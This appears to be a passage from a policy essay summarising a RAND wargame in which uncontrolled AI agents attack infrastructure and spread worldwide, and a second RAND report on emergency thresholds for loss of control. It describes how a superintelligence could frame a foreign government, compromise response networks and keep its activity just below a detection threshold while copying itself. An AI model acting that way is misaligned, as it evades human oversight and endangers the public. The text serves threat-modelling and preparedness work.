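A RAND exercise shows how hard it might be to decide on any of these steps. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, held over two months from spring 2025. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers for two hours. In the first half, they learned of a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and public utilities that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. In the second half, set a week later, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and had spread through computer systems worldwide.

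In the first half, the participants could not establish who had attacked. If China was responsible, they wanted to mobilise against it, but if the culprit was a rogue AI, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. Delay would also have been dangerous, because a system that doubled every three days would grow about fivefold in the week between the two halves. Identifying the culprit can take that long even inside one company, as it did at OpenAI in July 2026.

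The participants also didn't know which systems to shut down, whether the government could do so, or what harm a shutdown would cause. Many vehicles and robots come from foreign manufacturers, whose cooperation the government would need. Once the participants knew they were facing an AI, they didn't know its goals or how to communicate with it. Some pointed out that it had probably compromised the telephone and data networks they would use to organise a response.

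The two groups that discussed what the public should do reached no consensus. Some participants wanted civilians to help, possibly by destroying dangerous machines, while others feared that vigilantes would wreck equipment needed to end the crisis. The participants also found some measures that made sense whoever the attacker was, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure.

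Smith and colleagues' scenario assumes that the AI spread widely before anyone identified it, so the exercise can't show how likely that is. It is better evidence of what decision-makers would lack. A superintelligence could exploit those gaps by planting evidence against a foreign government. If it succeeded, the United States might confront the country whose help it most needed to stop the AI.

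Somani and colleagues, in another RAND report, found that governments also lack a clear threshold for declaring an emergency, and that there is no consensus on which abilities could lead to loss of control or which warning signs are best. They warn that containment may fail if an AI gains control of substantial resources before anyone detects it. They recommend that developers write and rehearse procedures for raising the alarm, and that governments track computing resources.

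A threshold agreed in advance would save time, because officials would not have to debate during a crisis whether the evidence was strong enough. But a superintelligence that knew the threshold could keep its visible activity just below it while it spread. Governments could make this harder by setting the threshold so low that even one unexplained copy on an outside machine triggered a search, but this would cause more false alarms.
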